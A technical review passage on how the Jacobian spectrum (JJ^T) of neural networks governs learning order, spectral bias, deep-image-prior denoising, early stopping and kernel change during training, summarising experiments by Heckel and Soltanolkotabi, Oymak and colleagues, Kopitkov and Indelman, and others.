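### How the measurements relate to JJ^T

Real measurements are rarely random mixtures, but Liang, Bell and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem for any A with independent rows in *Analysis of Deep Image Prior and Exploiting Self-Guidance for Image Reconstruction*, which Alkhouri and colleagues later present. The theorem assumes a constant JJ^T, a starting output of zero, noise-free measurements and training to convergence. The outcome depends on two sets of images: those that A maps to zero and so cannot detect, and those that the linearised network can produce, which are the combinations of patterns w_i with σ_i above zero.

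- **All singular values are positive.** The reconstruction agrees with every measurement, and its error is an undetectable image. In the eight-pixel example, the error is zero at the observed pixels and non-zero at the missing ones.
- **Some singular values are zero, and the network cannot produce any undetectable image except zero.** The error then depends only on x_N, the part of the true image that the network cannot produce. It equals −x_N + K^½(AK^½)^†Ax_N, where K = JJ^T. (The review prints K in place of the first K^½.)
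- **The same holds, and the network can produce the true image.** The reconstruction is exact. If the eight-pixel generator had singular values of zero above frequency 1, four pixels would be enough to determine the three components that remain.

The published statements need two corrections. First, for positive singular values, the error can vanish even if the true image has an undetectable part, contrary to both papers. It vanishes for images of the form JJ^T A^T b, where b is any vector. One example is the mixture of 0.912 constant and 0.088 alternating, which the narrow filter recovers exactly from half its pixels. Second, for the other two cases, both papers require only that the true image have no component among the undetectable images that the network can produce. This condition is too weak in general, because gradient descent can add an undetectable pattern that the true image lacks.

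In practice JJ^T is seldom exactly singular, but many of its eigenvalues can be tiny. Liang and colleagues expect the early iterations to resemble the singular case, because the output has hardly changed along the directions with tiny eigenvalues. The error can therefore fall at first and then rise slowly towards the level of the non-singular case, so early stopping may help even without noise.

Fourier measurements are the worst match for a circulant kernel. Both A and JJ^T then act on each frequency separately, and the update never carries information from a measured frequency to an unmeasured one. Liang and colleagues derive the expected squared error after t steps for noise of variance s² per measurement:

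Σ_i [ (1 − ησ_i² m_i)^(2t) |x̂_i|² + s² (1 − (1 − ησ_i² m_i)^t)² ],

where x̂_i is now the i-th Fourier coefficient of the true image, and m_i is 1 if the scanner measures that frequency and 0 if not. When m_i = 0, the first factor stays at 1 for ever. The generator fills in missing pixels but leaves missing frequencies at zero, however quickly its spectrum decays.

One test used a one-dimensional square signal with some of its Fourier coefficients missing. The deep decoder's error soon stopped improving, and the eigenvectors of its kernel were close to Fourier waves. An encoder–decoder network that used wavelet transforms to change resolution had eigenvectors less like waves, and its error kept improving slowly before it overfitted.

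Scanners with several receiver coils are a milder case. Each coil weights the image by its own sensitivity map before the Fourier transform. This mixes neighbouring frequencies, so the argument no longer holds exactly. The evidence on early stopping in MRI is mixed. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that, with one eighth of the Fourier data, stopping a deep decoder after about 2,000 iterations was only slightly better than training it to convergence. When Liang and colleagues trained a U-Net, a standard encoder–decoder network, the quality of its reconstructions peaked early and then declined.

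### Fixed filters, two layers and great width

The calculation depends on the fixed filter. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues, 2019) indicates what happens without one. It derives the covariance between output pixels over random weights for convolutional networks with random filters and infinitely many channels. Up to a constant, this covariance is also the part of JJ^T that comes from training the output weights, because the derivative with respect to an output weight is the activation of its channel. If the input is white noise and the activation is ReLU, the formula gives a correlation of 1/π between any two different pixels, whatever their distance. Since the off-diagonal entries are all equal, this part of JJ^T has one eigenvalue for the constant pattern and another, shared by every non-zero frequency. Further convolutional layers do not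 separate the non-zero frequencies, because the covariance at a given distance depends only on the previous layer's covariance at that distance and at zero. The eigenvalues do differ between these frequencies if the network interpolates between layers or the input is already smooth. In experiments, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that trainable filters largely remove the generator's bias toward images over noise.

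Depth weakens the symmetry argument. Cheng and colleagues show that additional convolutions, downsampling and skip connections (which pass a layer's output directly to a later layer) keep the covariance dependent on distance alone, but that upsampling generally does not. The deep decoder upsamples in nearly every layer, so sines and cosines only approximate the singular vectors of its Jacobian. Alkhouri and colleagues note that the kernel is hard to derive analytically for networks with more than two layers. The two-layer formula also omits channel normalisation, and it describes training only when the network is wide enough to keep J near its starting value.

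## Fitting experiments that compare structured signals with noise

The formulas for generators with fixed filters predict that smooth signals take fewer training steps to fit than noise, but they are exact only for networks with two very wide layers. Researchers can test the prediction on ordinary networks without computing a Jacobian by training the same network on different targets, or different networks on the same target, and counting the steps each fit takes.

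### An image and noise in four generators

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi ran such a test in the same paper as their denoising theorem. They trained four convolutional generators to reproduce an image and, separately, to reproduce pure noise. All four had five layers, with 1, 4 or 16 times as many parameters as output values. Two of them, including the deep decoder, have fixed interpolation filters, while the other two have trainable filters.

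With fixed filters, the generators needed less than a tenth as many steps to fit the image as to fit the noise. With trainable filters the gap was smaller, and nearly vanished in the most over-parameterised networks. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi then fitted 100 photographs from the ImageNet dataset and again found that images took far fewer steps than noise.

In a linear model, a tenfold difference in steps corresponds to a tenfold difference in σ². If σ² were ten times larger for all the patterns that make up an image than for those that make up the noise, the model would have fitted about 37% of the noise by the time it had fitted 99% of the image. Real spectra are more spread out, so this is only a rough guide, but a tenfold gap is enough for useful denoising, though it falls well short of cleanly separating the image from the noise.

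The shrinking gap for trainable filters agrees with Cheng and colleagues' infinite-width calculation, in which random filters alone do not separate the non-zero frequencies. This is awkward for the theory because adding channels brings a network with trainable filters closer to the regime that the closeness theorems cover, but in these experiments it also removed most of the learning order that the theorems were meant to explain.

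### A checkerboard takes as long as noise

Unlike a photograph, noise is unpredictable and has much of its energy at high frequencies. A checkerboard in which each pixel differs from its neighbours is predictable, but it varies at the highest frequency an image can have. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that a generator fits it as slowly as it fits noise.

The dual kernel gives the same result for the eight-pixel signal, where the alternating pattern takes about ten times as many steps as the constant one. These generators first fit what lies along their strong patterns, as photographs do. The checkerboard result shows that a simple, regular image isn't necessarily fitted first.

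Heckel and Soltanolkotabi also found that the weights moved only slightly from their starting values when fitting an image, but a great deal when fitting noise. A linear model behaves the same way. In the eight-pixel generator with the narrow filter, compared with a constant image of equal energy, white noise requires about twice as much movement and the alternating pattern requires 3.2 times as much. Since J changes as the weights move, a linearised model should be more accurate for an image than for noise.

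### Denoising scores and their optimisers

In Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's denoising comparison, the over-parameterised deep decoder reached a PSNR of 28.08 dB, against 25.76 dB for the deep image prior and 25.52 dB for BM3D. The deep image prior's mean squared error was therefore about 1.7 times the deep decoder's. In the experiments of Ulyanov and colleagues, however, the colour version of BM3D scored slightly higher than the deep image prior.

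The scores are weaker evidence for the spectral account than the step counts, partly because of the optimisers. BM3D involves no network or training. For networks, *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters* reports that kernel theory predicts the denoising filter under gradient descent but not under Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. The deep image prior's score comes from Ulyanov and colleagues' settings, and researchers usually train that network with Adam. It is unclear whether plain gradient descent or Adam produced the deep decoder's 28.08 dB.

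Other components also differ between the two networks. *Deep Random Projector Accelerated Deep Image Prior* (Li, 2023) attributes the deep image prior's good results to the combination of its architecture, over-parameterisation, first-order optimiser and early stopping. A difference in PSNR does not show which of these is responsible.

The order of learning can depend on the optimiser. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026), a theoretical study of matrix factorisation (where the model is a product of matrices), concludes that no single ranking of optimisers by their bias towards strong components is adequate. For example, the optimiser Muon can quickly learn weak components and also quickly remove components absent from the target.

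### True and random labels

A similar comparison in classification replaces the image with correct labels and the noise with random labels. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) used gradient descent to train a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on two classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and two from CIFAR (small colour photographs). The labels were true, random or worst-case, where the worst case was the eigenvector of the infinite-width kernel with the smallest eigenvalue.

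The network fitted the true labels fastest, the random labels more slowly, and the worst-case labels extremely slowly. Arora and colleagues proved that the length of the residual follows the formula for a linear model at every step, to within any chosen precision, if the network is wide enough. The true labels lay mostly along the leading eigenvectors, whereas random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. Like the checkerboard, the worst-case labels are not random, yet the network learns them even more slowly than random labels.

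The same quantities appear in a bound on the test error. Write K for the infinite-width kernel. When the weights start small, they travel a distance of about √(y^T K^(−1) y) to fit the labels y, where

y^T K^(−1) y = Σ_i ⟨w_i, y⟩²/σ_i².

Arora and colleagues proved that the test error is at most about √(2 y^T K^(−1) y/n). This bound can be computed before training and does not depend on the width. As they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, the bound and the measured test error rose roughly together.

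The bound is uninformative for random labels, as it should be. For inputs of length one, the diagonal entries of K are all ½, so its eigenvalues average ½ and their reciprocals average at least 2. Random labels of +1 and −1 have an expected weight of one along every eigenvector, so the expected value of y^T K^(−1) y is at least 2n and the bound is about 2 or more, but an error rate is never above 1. The bound falls below 1 only if the labels lie along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are typically above 2, which is four times the average.

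### Sums of sine waves

When the targets are labels, the strong patterns have to be computed from the data. In one dimension, the theory predicts their shape, so an experiment can include several in the target and track each separately. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* describes such a test on 200 equally spaced points. The target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, ..., 50, and the network had six layers of 256 ReLU units.

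The network learned the low frequencies first both when all ten waves had the same amplitude and when the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. The second result, which the residual formula predicts, is more informative because it shows that the network does not simply fit the largest parts of the target first.

Another experiment added noise of a chosen frequency to MNIST labels. Low-frequency noise raised the lowest validation error the network reached during training, while high-frequency noise hardly affected it, even at larger amplitudes. With high-frequency noise, the validation error dipped early in training and then rose. Tracking the network's output on a set of kernel eigenfunctions showed that this happened because the output matched the true labels at around step 200, when the error was lowest, and then began to fit the noise.

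*FreIE* (2025) repeated the design with a sum of three sine waves and reproduced the order. It then found the bias in both linear and non-linear models that forecast time series. Changing the activation function reduced the bias in a small fully connected network but not in the forecasting models, so the bias in those models does not come from the activation function alone.

*Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small fully connected network was trained as a generative model to turn random noise into images made of one low and one high frequency. The network learned the low-frequency pattern quickly, but the high-frequency pattern was still absent when training ended. The paper suggests that early concentration on low frequencies can permanently destroy the capacity to produce high ones. The experiment does not establish this, because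 a component with a very small σ_i would also be missing after any run of moderate length.

Changing the architecture shifts the learning order in the direction the spectrum predicts. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks have trainable curves in place of fixed activation functions. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), their kernels have flatter spectra than those of ordinary networks, and in published experiments they captured high-frequency signals within a few iterations. The guide adds that very fine grids for these curves may make the network more sensitive to noise, as one would expect from a flatter spectrum.

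The low-to-high frequency order also has exceptions. *Natural Spectral Fusion* (2025) notes that frequencies can interleave when the data change during training or under strong data augmentation. It lists depth, width, activation, normalisation, data distribution and regularisation among the factors that influence the order.

### The deep image prior, frequency by frequency

Chakrabarty and Maji applied the two-frequency test to convolutional networks. Their target was a one-dimensional signal, the sum of two waves of amplitude 1 with frequencies 5 and 50. They fitted it with a ten-layer convolutional encoder–decoder of 256 channels and counted a frequency as learned once its squared amplitude error fell to 0.01. The network learned frequency 5 after 45 iterations and frequency 50 after 151.

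They then replaced every convolutional layer with a fully connected one, and both frequencies converged at the same time, whatever the depth or width. This is consistent with the calculated spectra of fully connected networks, which apply to a different arrangement. In those calculations, the network receives a position as input and returns one value, so a target of n values involves n inputs. Here the whole signal is the output for a single fixed input. Each output value has its own weights in the last layer, and in the infinite-width limit the gradients of different outputs are perpendicular. JJ^T is therefore a multiple of the identity, so all its eigenvalues are equal and the theory predicts that no frequency is learned before another.

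The difference carries over to denoising. Chakrabarty and Maji fitted nine noisy images and recorded the best PSNR that each network reached at any point in training:

| Network | Mean PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| Deep image prior (convolutional) | 27.47 |
| Fully connected network from pixel coordinates to intensities | 27.58 |
| Fully connected encoder–decoder, 128 units per layer | 20.54 |
| Fully connected encoder–decoder, 2,048 units per layer | 19.17 |

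The two networks with a frequency bias denoised well, and the two without it did badly. Convolution is therefore not necessary for this kind of denoising, although the coordinate network was much slower. On one image it began to fit the noise at around 50,000 iterations, compared with 500 for the deep image prior.

They also tested cases where the method should fail by adding low-frequency noise to two finely detailed pictures. After 20 iterations the network had fitted the noise but not the detail, and after 500 it had fitted everything. It never produced the clean image. Changing only the noise reversed the usual outcome, which is stronger evidence for a frequency-based explanation than another success on white noise would be.

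Interpolating by a larger factor between layers gave smoother output after the same number of iterations, as a wider fixed filter would. The gap between learning the two frequencies grew with depth but shrank with width, and networks with 1,280 channels generally learned the higher frequency first. Cheng and colleagues' formula gives nearly equal eigenvalues for wide networks, which can explain why the order disappears but not why it reverses.

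### Whitened data and the order of examples

Classifiers also learn training examples in a fairly consistent order across repeated training runs and different architectures. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, traced part of this order to the raw images. They analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, and found that when the layers are very wide, the weights converge fastest along the largest principal components of the data, the directions in which the inputs vary most. At the start of training, each step multiplies the error along component j by 1 − μd_jL, where μ is the step size, d_j is the squared singular value of the data table for that component, and L is the number of layers. This is the residual formula for linear regression with the rate multiplied by L.

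To compare non-linear networks with this theory, they scored each example by how early an ensemble of networks classifies it correctly. The scores from a small convolutional network and from its linear version had a correlation of 0.85. In another test, they found the smallest number of principal components that a linear classifier needs to get each example right. The fewer components an example needed, the earlier the convolutional networks tended to learn it (correlation −0.93).

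Whitening makes the inputs vary equally in every direction, so all the d_j become equal and the learning order should disappear. As expected, two groups of linear networks trained on whitened images no longer agreed closely on which examples were easy. With VGG-19, a deep convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10, the agreement between groups fell much less overall, but it dropped by half among the 20% of examples that the networks learned fastest. The principal components of the images therefore explain much of the order at the beginning of training but only part of it later.

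Whitening also affects how networks learn random labels. Two-layer linear networks learned shuffled labels more slowly than true ones, but learned both at the same speed after whitening. In a related test with non-linear networks, Hacohen and Weinshall constructed labels that depended only on the first 10, 50 or 500 principal components, starting from either true or shuffled labels. As the theory predicts, the networks learned fastest when the labels depended on the fewest components, and it made little difference whether the original labels had been true or shuffled.

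They also amplified either the strongest or the weakest 1.5% of the principal components of CIFAR-10 images. Early stopping helped considerably more when they amplified the weak components. This supports the link between early stopping and the spectrum, although natural images may have less noise in their weak components than the theory assumes.

### Early training that looks linear in the inputs

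The principal-component results suggest a simpler explanation for many fitting experiments. A network may start by learning a linear function of its raw inputs, and the order of learning may reflect the statistics of those inputs. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* that this happens for two-layer fully connected networks with suitable high-dimensional inputs.

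Two random inputs in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so their normalised inner product t is close to zero. For small t, the ReLU kernel for the hidden weights is approximately t/4 + t²/(2π). At t = 0.1, the first term is 0.025 and the second is 0.0016. The off-diagonal entries of JJ^T are therefore almost proportional to the inner products of the inputs, as they are for a linear model.

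Hu and colleagues turned this into a bound. With n examples in d dimensions, the linear part of JJ^T has a largest eigenvalue of order n/d, and the remainder has norm at most of order n/d^(1+α), where α is a constant below ¼. Anything not linear in the inputs therefore starts out slower by a factor of at least order d^α. For gradient descent on the hidden layer, they proved that the network and the linear model agree for on the order of d log(d)/η steps. If the output layer also trains, the matching model may need an extra feature that depends on the length of the input. The width only has to exceed d^(1+α), which can be far less than the number of training examples.

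In their experiments, a network with 256 hidden units was indistinguishable from the linear model for about 1,000 steps, after which the linear model stopped improving and the network continued to improve. A convolutional network with four hidden layers behaved the same way when it learned to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. Its test loss was split into the part that linear functions can reach and the rest. The loss followed the linear model closely for the first 1,000 steps, and the network made progress on the rest only after that.

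The early-linearity account matches the frozen-kernel account at the start of training, because Hu and colleagues derive the linear behaviour from JJ^T at the starting weights. The frozen-kernel account requires J to stay constant until the end of training, whereas early linearity requires J to stay close to its starting value only until the network has learned the linear part. After that, the network may leave the kernel regime.

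### Experiments that separate the two accounts

Comparing true and random labels does not distinguish between them. Hacohen and Weinshall showed that linear networks also learn true labels faster than random ones, so the result requires neither a non-linear network nor a Jacobian that stays constant throughout training.

The sine-wave experiments rule out linearity in the inputs as an explanation of the learning order. Their input is a single number between 0 and 1, and a linear function of one number is a straight line, which cannot contain ten frequencies. The image-fitting experiments rule it out too, because a generator's only input is a fixed array of random numbers, so there is no set of examples over which its output could be linear. In both cases the order must come from the architecture and the spectrum it produces.

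Whitening the inputs makes all directions equally strong, so it can test whether the order in which a classifier learns examples comes only from a linear function of the raw inputs. If it does, whitening should remove the order. In VGG-19 most of the order survived, so something other than the linear phase determines the order of the later examples.

That something could be a constant J with non-linear patterns, or a J that adapts. Hacohen and Weinshall have one piece of evidence for adaptation. They correlated how early networks learned an example with how many of its nearest neighbours share its class. Across four data sets, the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.51 when they measured neighbours on raw images, and from 0.54 to 0.85 when they measured them in the last hidden layer of the trained network. The learned representation thus predicted the order better than the inputs did. The comparison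 is partly circular, however, since an example that a network learns early is likely to end up close to others of its class.

Matching the order of learning is a weak test of whether the Jacobian J is constant, because J can grow or shift considerably while its strong patterns stay the strongest. Timing is a stricter test. In a linear model that starts near zero, a component whose amplitude error reaches 10% after 151 iterations has an error of about 50% after 45. By that calculation, Chakrabarty and Maji's convolutional network should have produced half of the frequency-50 wave by the time it had learned frequency 5, but its output at that point was a smooth curve. The fast wave started late and then grew quickly, which cannot happen with a constant J under plain gradient descent.

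## Jacobian spectra measured before, during and after training

The late, rapid growth of the fast wave in Chakrabarty and Maji's convolutional network could come from a change in J or from the optimiser altering the step sizes. Computing J at several points during training is a direct way to tell which. It is also a way to find the strong patterns of networks that are too deep or too narrow for a formula.

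### What a spectrum costs

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives one row of J per backward pass. ResNet-20, a convolutional classifier with 20 layers and about 0.27 million parameters, has 2,997 output values when it sorts 999 images into three classes. Its J therefore has about 800 million entries and takes up 3.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. JJ^T has only 2,997 rows and columns, or 9 million entries, and a program can compute it block by block without storing all of J. The eigenvalues of JJ^T are the σ_i², and its eigenvectors are the w_i.

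Forming JJ^T loses precision because it squares the singular values. Single precision keeps about seven digits, so rounding error hides any σ_i below roughly 1/3,000 of σ_1.

The spectrum also becomes much harder to compute as the dataset grows. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, which gives 500,000 output values, so JJ^T would take up a terabyte. ResNet-20 then has fewer parameters than outputs, so it is no longer over-parameterised and at least 230,000 of the eigenvalues must be zero. For the language model BERT, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, tracked the conjugate kernel instead of JJ^T. The conjugate kernel contains the inner products of the last hidden layer's activations. It is the part of JJ^T that comes from the output weights, and computing it takes only forward passes.

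One number is much cheaper than a spectrum. A single backward pass gives J^T y for any target y, and

‖J^T y‖² = Σ_i σ_i² ⟨w_i, y⟩².

Dividing ‖J^T y‖² by ‖y‖² gives the average of the σ_i², weighted by how much of the target's energy lies along each pattern. For a white-noise target, the expected value of this ratio is the unweighted average of all the σ_i². If the output starts at zero, ‖J^T y‖² is the rate at which the loss begins to fall.

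Heckel and Soltanolkotabi computed this number for a deep decoder and the deep image prior at random starting weights, and in both networks it was much larger for natural images than for noise of the same norm. They conclude that natural images lie in the span of the leading singular vectors, but the result supports only a weaker claim, because a small part of the target along a very strong pattern can dominate the sum. In the three-component model with squared singular values 1, 0.1 and 0.01, a target with 10% of its energy along the fast pattern and 90% along the slow one scores 0.109, slightly more than the 0.1 for a target entirely along the middle pattern. Yet after 100 steps with η = 0.5, a third of the first target's energy is still unfitted, compared with practically none of the second's. Average brightness could have this effect for images, since a picture with only positive pixel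 values has a large component along the constant pattern, which is usually one of the strongest.

### A residual network before and after training

Oymak and colleagues measured full Jacobian spectra to test their theory of information and nuisance spaces. To limit computation, they used only 999 CIFAR-10 images, 333 each of automobiles, airplanes and birds. They trained a ResNet-20 on the squared loss, without batch normalisation or a softmax, to match the theory. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, for 400 epochs with a batch size of 128. They randomly cropped and flipped the images, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 260 and 360.

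Before and after training, the Jacobian had tens of large singular values and many small ones. Oymak and colleagues defined the information space as the span of the 50 leading left singular vectors. The paper gives the total number of dimensions as about 30,000, but three outputs for each of 999 images make 2,997. The information space therefore has 1.7% of the dimensions, and a random target would have about 1.7% of its energy there. They measured the share of the label vector's norm in this space, which is the square root of the share of its energy.

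| Run | Jacobian | Share of label norm | Share of label energy | Share of starting residual's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, correct labels | At the start | 0.724 | 52% | 78% |
| | After training | 0.987 | 97% | 95% |
| Adam, correct labels | At the start | 0.702 | 49% | 66% |
| | After training | 0.997 | 99% | 98% |
| SGD, 50% wrong labels | At the start | 0.587 | 34% | 41% |
| | After training | 0.751 | 56% | 58% |

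The labels were far better aligned with the starting Jacobian than a random target would be, and training then aligned the strong patterns even more closely with them. With SGD and correct labels, the distance the parameters would have to move to fit the information-space part of the labels also fell by 42%. The bias term in Oymak and colleagues' error bound, which is twice the share of the norm outside the information space, fell from 1.38, too large to be useful, to 0.32.

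A trivial pattern probably accounts for much of the starting figures. Each label is a list of two zeros and a one, so a vector with the same value for every image and class already accounts for a third of the label energy. If this constant pattern is among ResNet-20's strongest, as is usual with ReLU activations, the leading directions at the start held only about 29% of the part of the labels that differs between images, rising to 96% after training. Under the same assumption, the 34% at the start of the run with wrong labels is almost entirely the constant pattern.

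The same subtraction implies that, when half the labels were wrong, much of J's adaptation was to the wrong labels. Oymak and colleagues replaced each corrupted label with one of the other two classes at random, so the true class accounts for only 1/16 of the energy that varies between images. After 800 epochs, the leading 50 directions held about 35% of that varying energy.

In that run, the test error fell quickly to its minimum at about epoch 100, the best time to stop, and then rose steadily while the training error kept falling. Oymak and colleagues split the test residual using the Jacobian from epoch 100. The part in the information space dropped sharply and stayed low, while the part in the nuisance space slowly grew, as in their linear regression example. They repeated the experiment with 25%, 75% and 100% of the labels corrupted. With more corruption, a larger share of the label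 energy lay in the nuisance space and the test error was higher.

The residual plots are weaker evidence than the table. For correct labels, Oymak and colleagues projected the residual onto the leading vectors of the final Jacobian and found that it shrank quickly along those vectors and slowly elsewhere. After 100 epochs, less than 0.04% of the initial residual energy remained in the information space with Adam, and about 1% with SGD. But 97% of the label energy lies along the final Jacobian's leading vectors, so any network that fits its labels would reduce its error mostly along them. A prediction has to use a Jacobian measured beforehand, and nearly half of the label energy lay outside the 50 strongest directions of the starting Jacobian.

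### A deep decoder with four layers

The two-layer formula for convolutional generators gives sine waves as singular vectors, but it relies on a symmetry that upsampling breaks in a deeper decoder. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi therefore measured the Jacobian of a one-dimensional deep decoder with four layers, 64 channels and 512 output values. The decoder has 16,384 parameters, or 32 for each output, so its Jacobian has only 8.4 million entries. This was small enough to compute after 1, 50 and 3,500 steps of gradient descent.

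The five leading singular vectors were close to low-frequency waves and changed little throughout the run. Those at positions 20, 50, 100 and 150 contained increasingly high frequencies but were far from pure waves. The spectrum stayed concentrated on the smooth patterns. With 64 channels, the network is much narrower than the denoising theorem requires, so the low-to-high frequency order holds well outside the theorem's conditions. The precise form of the patterns matches the theorem only for the leading singular vectors.

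This stability seems to contradict the ResNet-20 result. The number of parameters per output cannot explain the difference, since ResNet-20 had about 90 and the decoder only 32. One possible explanation is that the decoder's filters are fixed while the classifier's are trainable. Another is that Oymak and colleagues report how much of the labels lies along the leading patterns, not how far each pattern rotated. The target may also matter, because a smooth signal lies along the decoder's strong patterns, whereas labels that depend on what an image shows lie partly along a random classifier's weak patterns, and fitting those moves the parameters further. No one has separated these explanations by measuring both networks in the same way.

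### How fast the kernel moves

The early epochs bring the largest changes. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD and compared the kernels K = JJ^T and K' at two times by the distance

S = 1 − Tr(KK') / (‖K‖_F ‖K'‖_F),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. S is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two kernels, read as long lists of numbers. Multiplying a kernel by a constant leaves S at zero.

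The kernel changed quickly during the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a constant speed, measured over intervals of 0.4 epochs. The region of low loss where training would end was also determined in this early period. Two copies of the network that continued with different random batches ended in the same region only if Fort and colleagues split them after it. Within three or four epochs, the current kernel performed about three times better than the starting one. Fort and colleagues found similar behaviour in a wider residual network and a simple convolutional network.

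The kernel distance S mainly reflects the strongest patterns. In the three-component model, swapping the fast and middle patterns gives S = 0.80, while swapping the middle and slow patterns gives only S = 0.008, although the time to fit each of those two components changes by a factor of ten. A small S therefore does not show that the slow part of the spectrum is unchanged.

Kopitkov and Indelman (2019), in *Neural Spectrum Alignment*, followed individual eigenvectors for much longer. Their network had six fully connected layers of 256 units and learned the *Mona Lisa* as a function of position, from 10,000 sampled points. They ran gradient descent for 600,000 iterations and lowered the learning rate every 100,000. Almost as soon as training began, the 20 leading eigenvectors of JJ^T contained about 90% of the target's energy, and the leading 200 contained about 98%. After 20,000 iterations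 the first few eigenvectors visibly resembled the painting. Each cut in the learning rate then spread information about the painting over more eigenvectors.

The eigenvalues grew throughout training, so the error along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues shrank faster than the starting spectrum implied. At the end, only 10% of the remaining error lay along the top 4,000 eigenvectors, and the error along the bottom 5,000 had barely changed. Kopitkov and Indelman note that single-precision arithmetic may have contributed to this. The remaining error was mostly high-frequency, and eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues had higher frequencies, as in the calculated spectra.

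They also found that the ten leading eigenvectors at the end of training lay almost entirely within the leading part of the spectrum at iteration 20,000, while those further down were much less stable. This comparison leaves out the first several thousand iterations, when the kernel changed most, so it supports using a spectrum measured early in training more than one measured at initialisation.

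Deeper networks aligned more strongly with the target. Extra width in two-layer networks raised the alignment only slightly. Kopitkov and Indelman found the same kind of alignment on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and with both SGD and Adam, but only in fully connected networks.

### Large steps and the curvature of the loss

In a linear model, training with step size η diverges if σ_1² exceeds 2/η. In Kopitkov and Indelman's networks, the largest eigenvalue, σ_1², grew to about this limit and then stayed there. They average the loss over N points, so their limit is 2N divided by the learning rate, or 80,000 for 10,000 points and their first learning rate of 0.25. When they lowered the learning rate, the limit rose and so did the eigenvalue. The pattern held across many depths, widths, learning rates and data sets.

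The largest eigenvalue of JJ^T is closely tied to the curvature of the loss. The matrix of second derivatives of the squared loss is

J^T J − Σ_i r_i ∇²f_i,

where ∇²f_i contains the second derivatives of output i. The second part shrinks with the residual, and J^T J has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JJ^T. Once the fit is good, σ_1² is therefore the steepest curvature of the loss, and gradient descent can only settle where that curvature is below 2/η.

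The two-parameter model f = ab shows why training does not simply diverge at the limit. With target 1 and residual r = 1 − ab, one step changes the kernel K = a² + b² by exactly

4ηr − 4ηr² + η²r²K.

When K is near the stability limit of 2/η, the residual changes sign at every step, so the term 4ηr roughly cancels over successive steps. The remaining term, ηr²(ηK − 4), is negative there, so oscillation lowers the kernel. For example, a = 2 and b = 0.5 fit the target exactly with K = 4.25. With a step size of 0.5, the limit is 4, so any small error grows, alternating in sign, until K drops below 4, and then dies out. In larger networks, the eigenvalue rises with learning until oscillation lowers it again.

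At this limit the strongest component is no longer the first to be fitted. If ησ_1² is 1.9, each step multiplies the error in that component by −0.9, so it shrinks more slowly than the error in a component with ησ_i² = 0.5, which is multiplied by 0.5. Halving the step size changes the leading factor to 0.05, and the leading error vanishes almost at once. Kopitkov and Indelman saw this in roughly the eight strongest components, along with a sudden drop in the training loss each time they lowered the learning rate. The closeness theorems assume steps too small for this to happen.

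### Step size, optimiser and the shape of the spectrum

Large steps also affect what a network learns. Wang and colleagues studied networks whose width is proportional to the number of examples, which is closer to practice than infinite width. In their main example, the network has 1,500 hidden units and trains on 2,000 examples with 1,000 input features each. The target depends mostly on a single hidden direction in the input and slightly on the input's length. They started every run from the same random weights and changed only the optimiser and the learning rate. For comparison, they computed the exact fit of the linearised model.

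| Training | Learning rate | Test error | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5.0 | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| Linearised model | – | 0.319 | Constant by definition |
| SGD | 22 | 0.238 | One large eigenvalue outside the rest |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Many large eigenvalues (a heavy tail) |

A separate large eigenvalue appeared only above a threshold learning rate, and its eigenvector aligned with the training labels. Networks whose spectrum changed did better than the linearised model, and those whose spectrum stayed the same did worse.

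The kernel can change even when the histogram of its eigenvalues looks the same. Wang and colleagues proved that, for small enough steps and a width that is a large enough multiple of the input dimension, the total change in the kernel has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) below some constant R. By a standard result in matrix theory, the squared shifts of all n eigenvalues then sum to at most R². Spread over 2,000 eigenvalues, a change of this size would not be visible in the histogram, but a single eigenvalue can still shift by as much as R. Learning one hidden direction may require only one such shift.

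A repeat of the comparison used a small convolutional network and two CIFAR classes. Under gradient descent, the spectrum of JJ^T hardly changed, and the network reached 79% test accuracy. With SGD, the spectrum developed a heavier tail and accuracy rose to 84%. Adam produced the heaviest tail and 86.4% accuracy. No new isolated eigenvalue appeared, because the network already had some at its random starting weights. Its leading patterns thus come partly from the architecture and the images, before the labels affect training.

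The large eigenvalues in a heavy tail help if their eigenvectors lie along directions that matter for the target, but a heavy tail is not useful in itself. When Wang and colleagues created one by drawing the starting weights from a distribution with extreme values, the trained network predicted worse than a constant guess.

### Depth and weight decay

In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) study the derivative of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, a different matrix from J. For a ReLU network with a fixed set of active units, this derivative is a product of the layers' weight matrices with the inactive units set to zero. They prove that the i-th singular value of a product of L layers behaves like exp(γ_i L) at random starting weights, with a different constant γ_i for each i. The ratio between neighbouring singular values therefore grows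 exponentially with depth.

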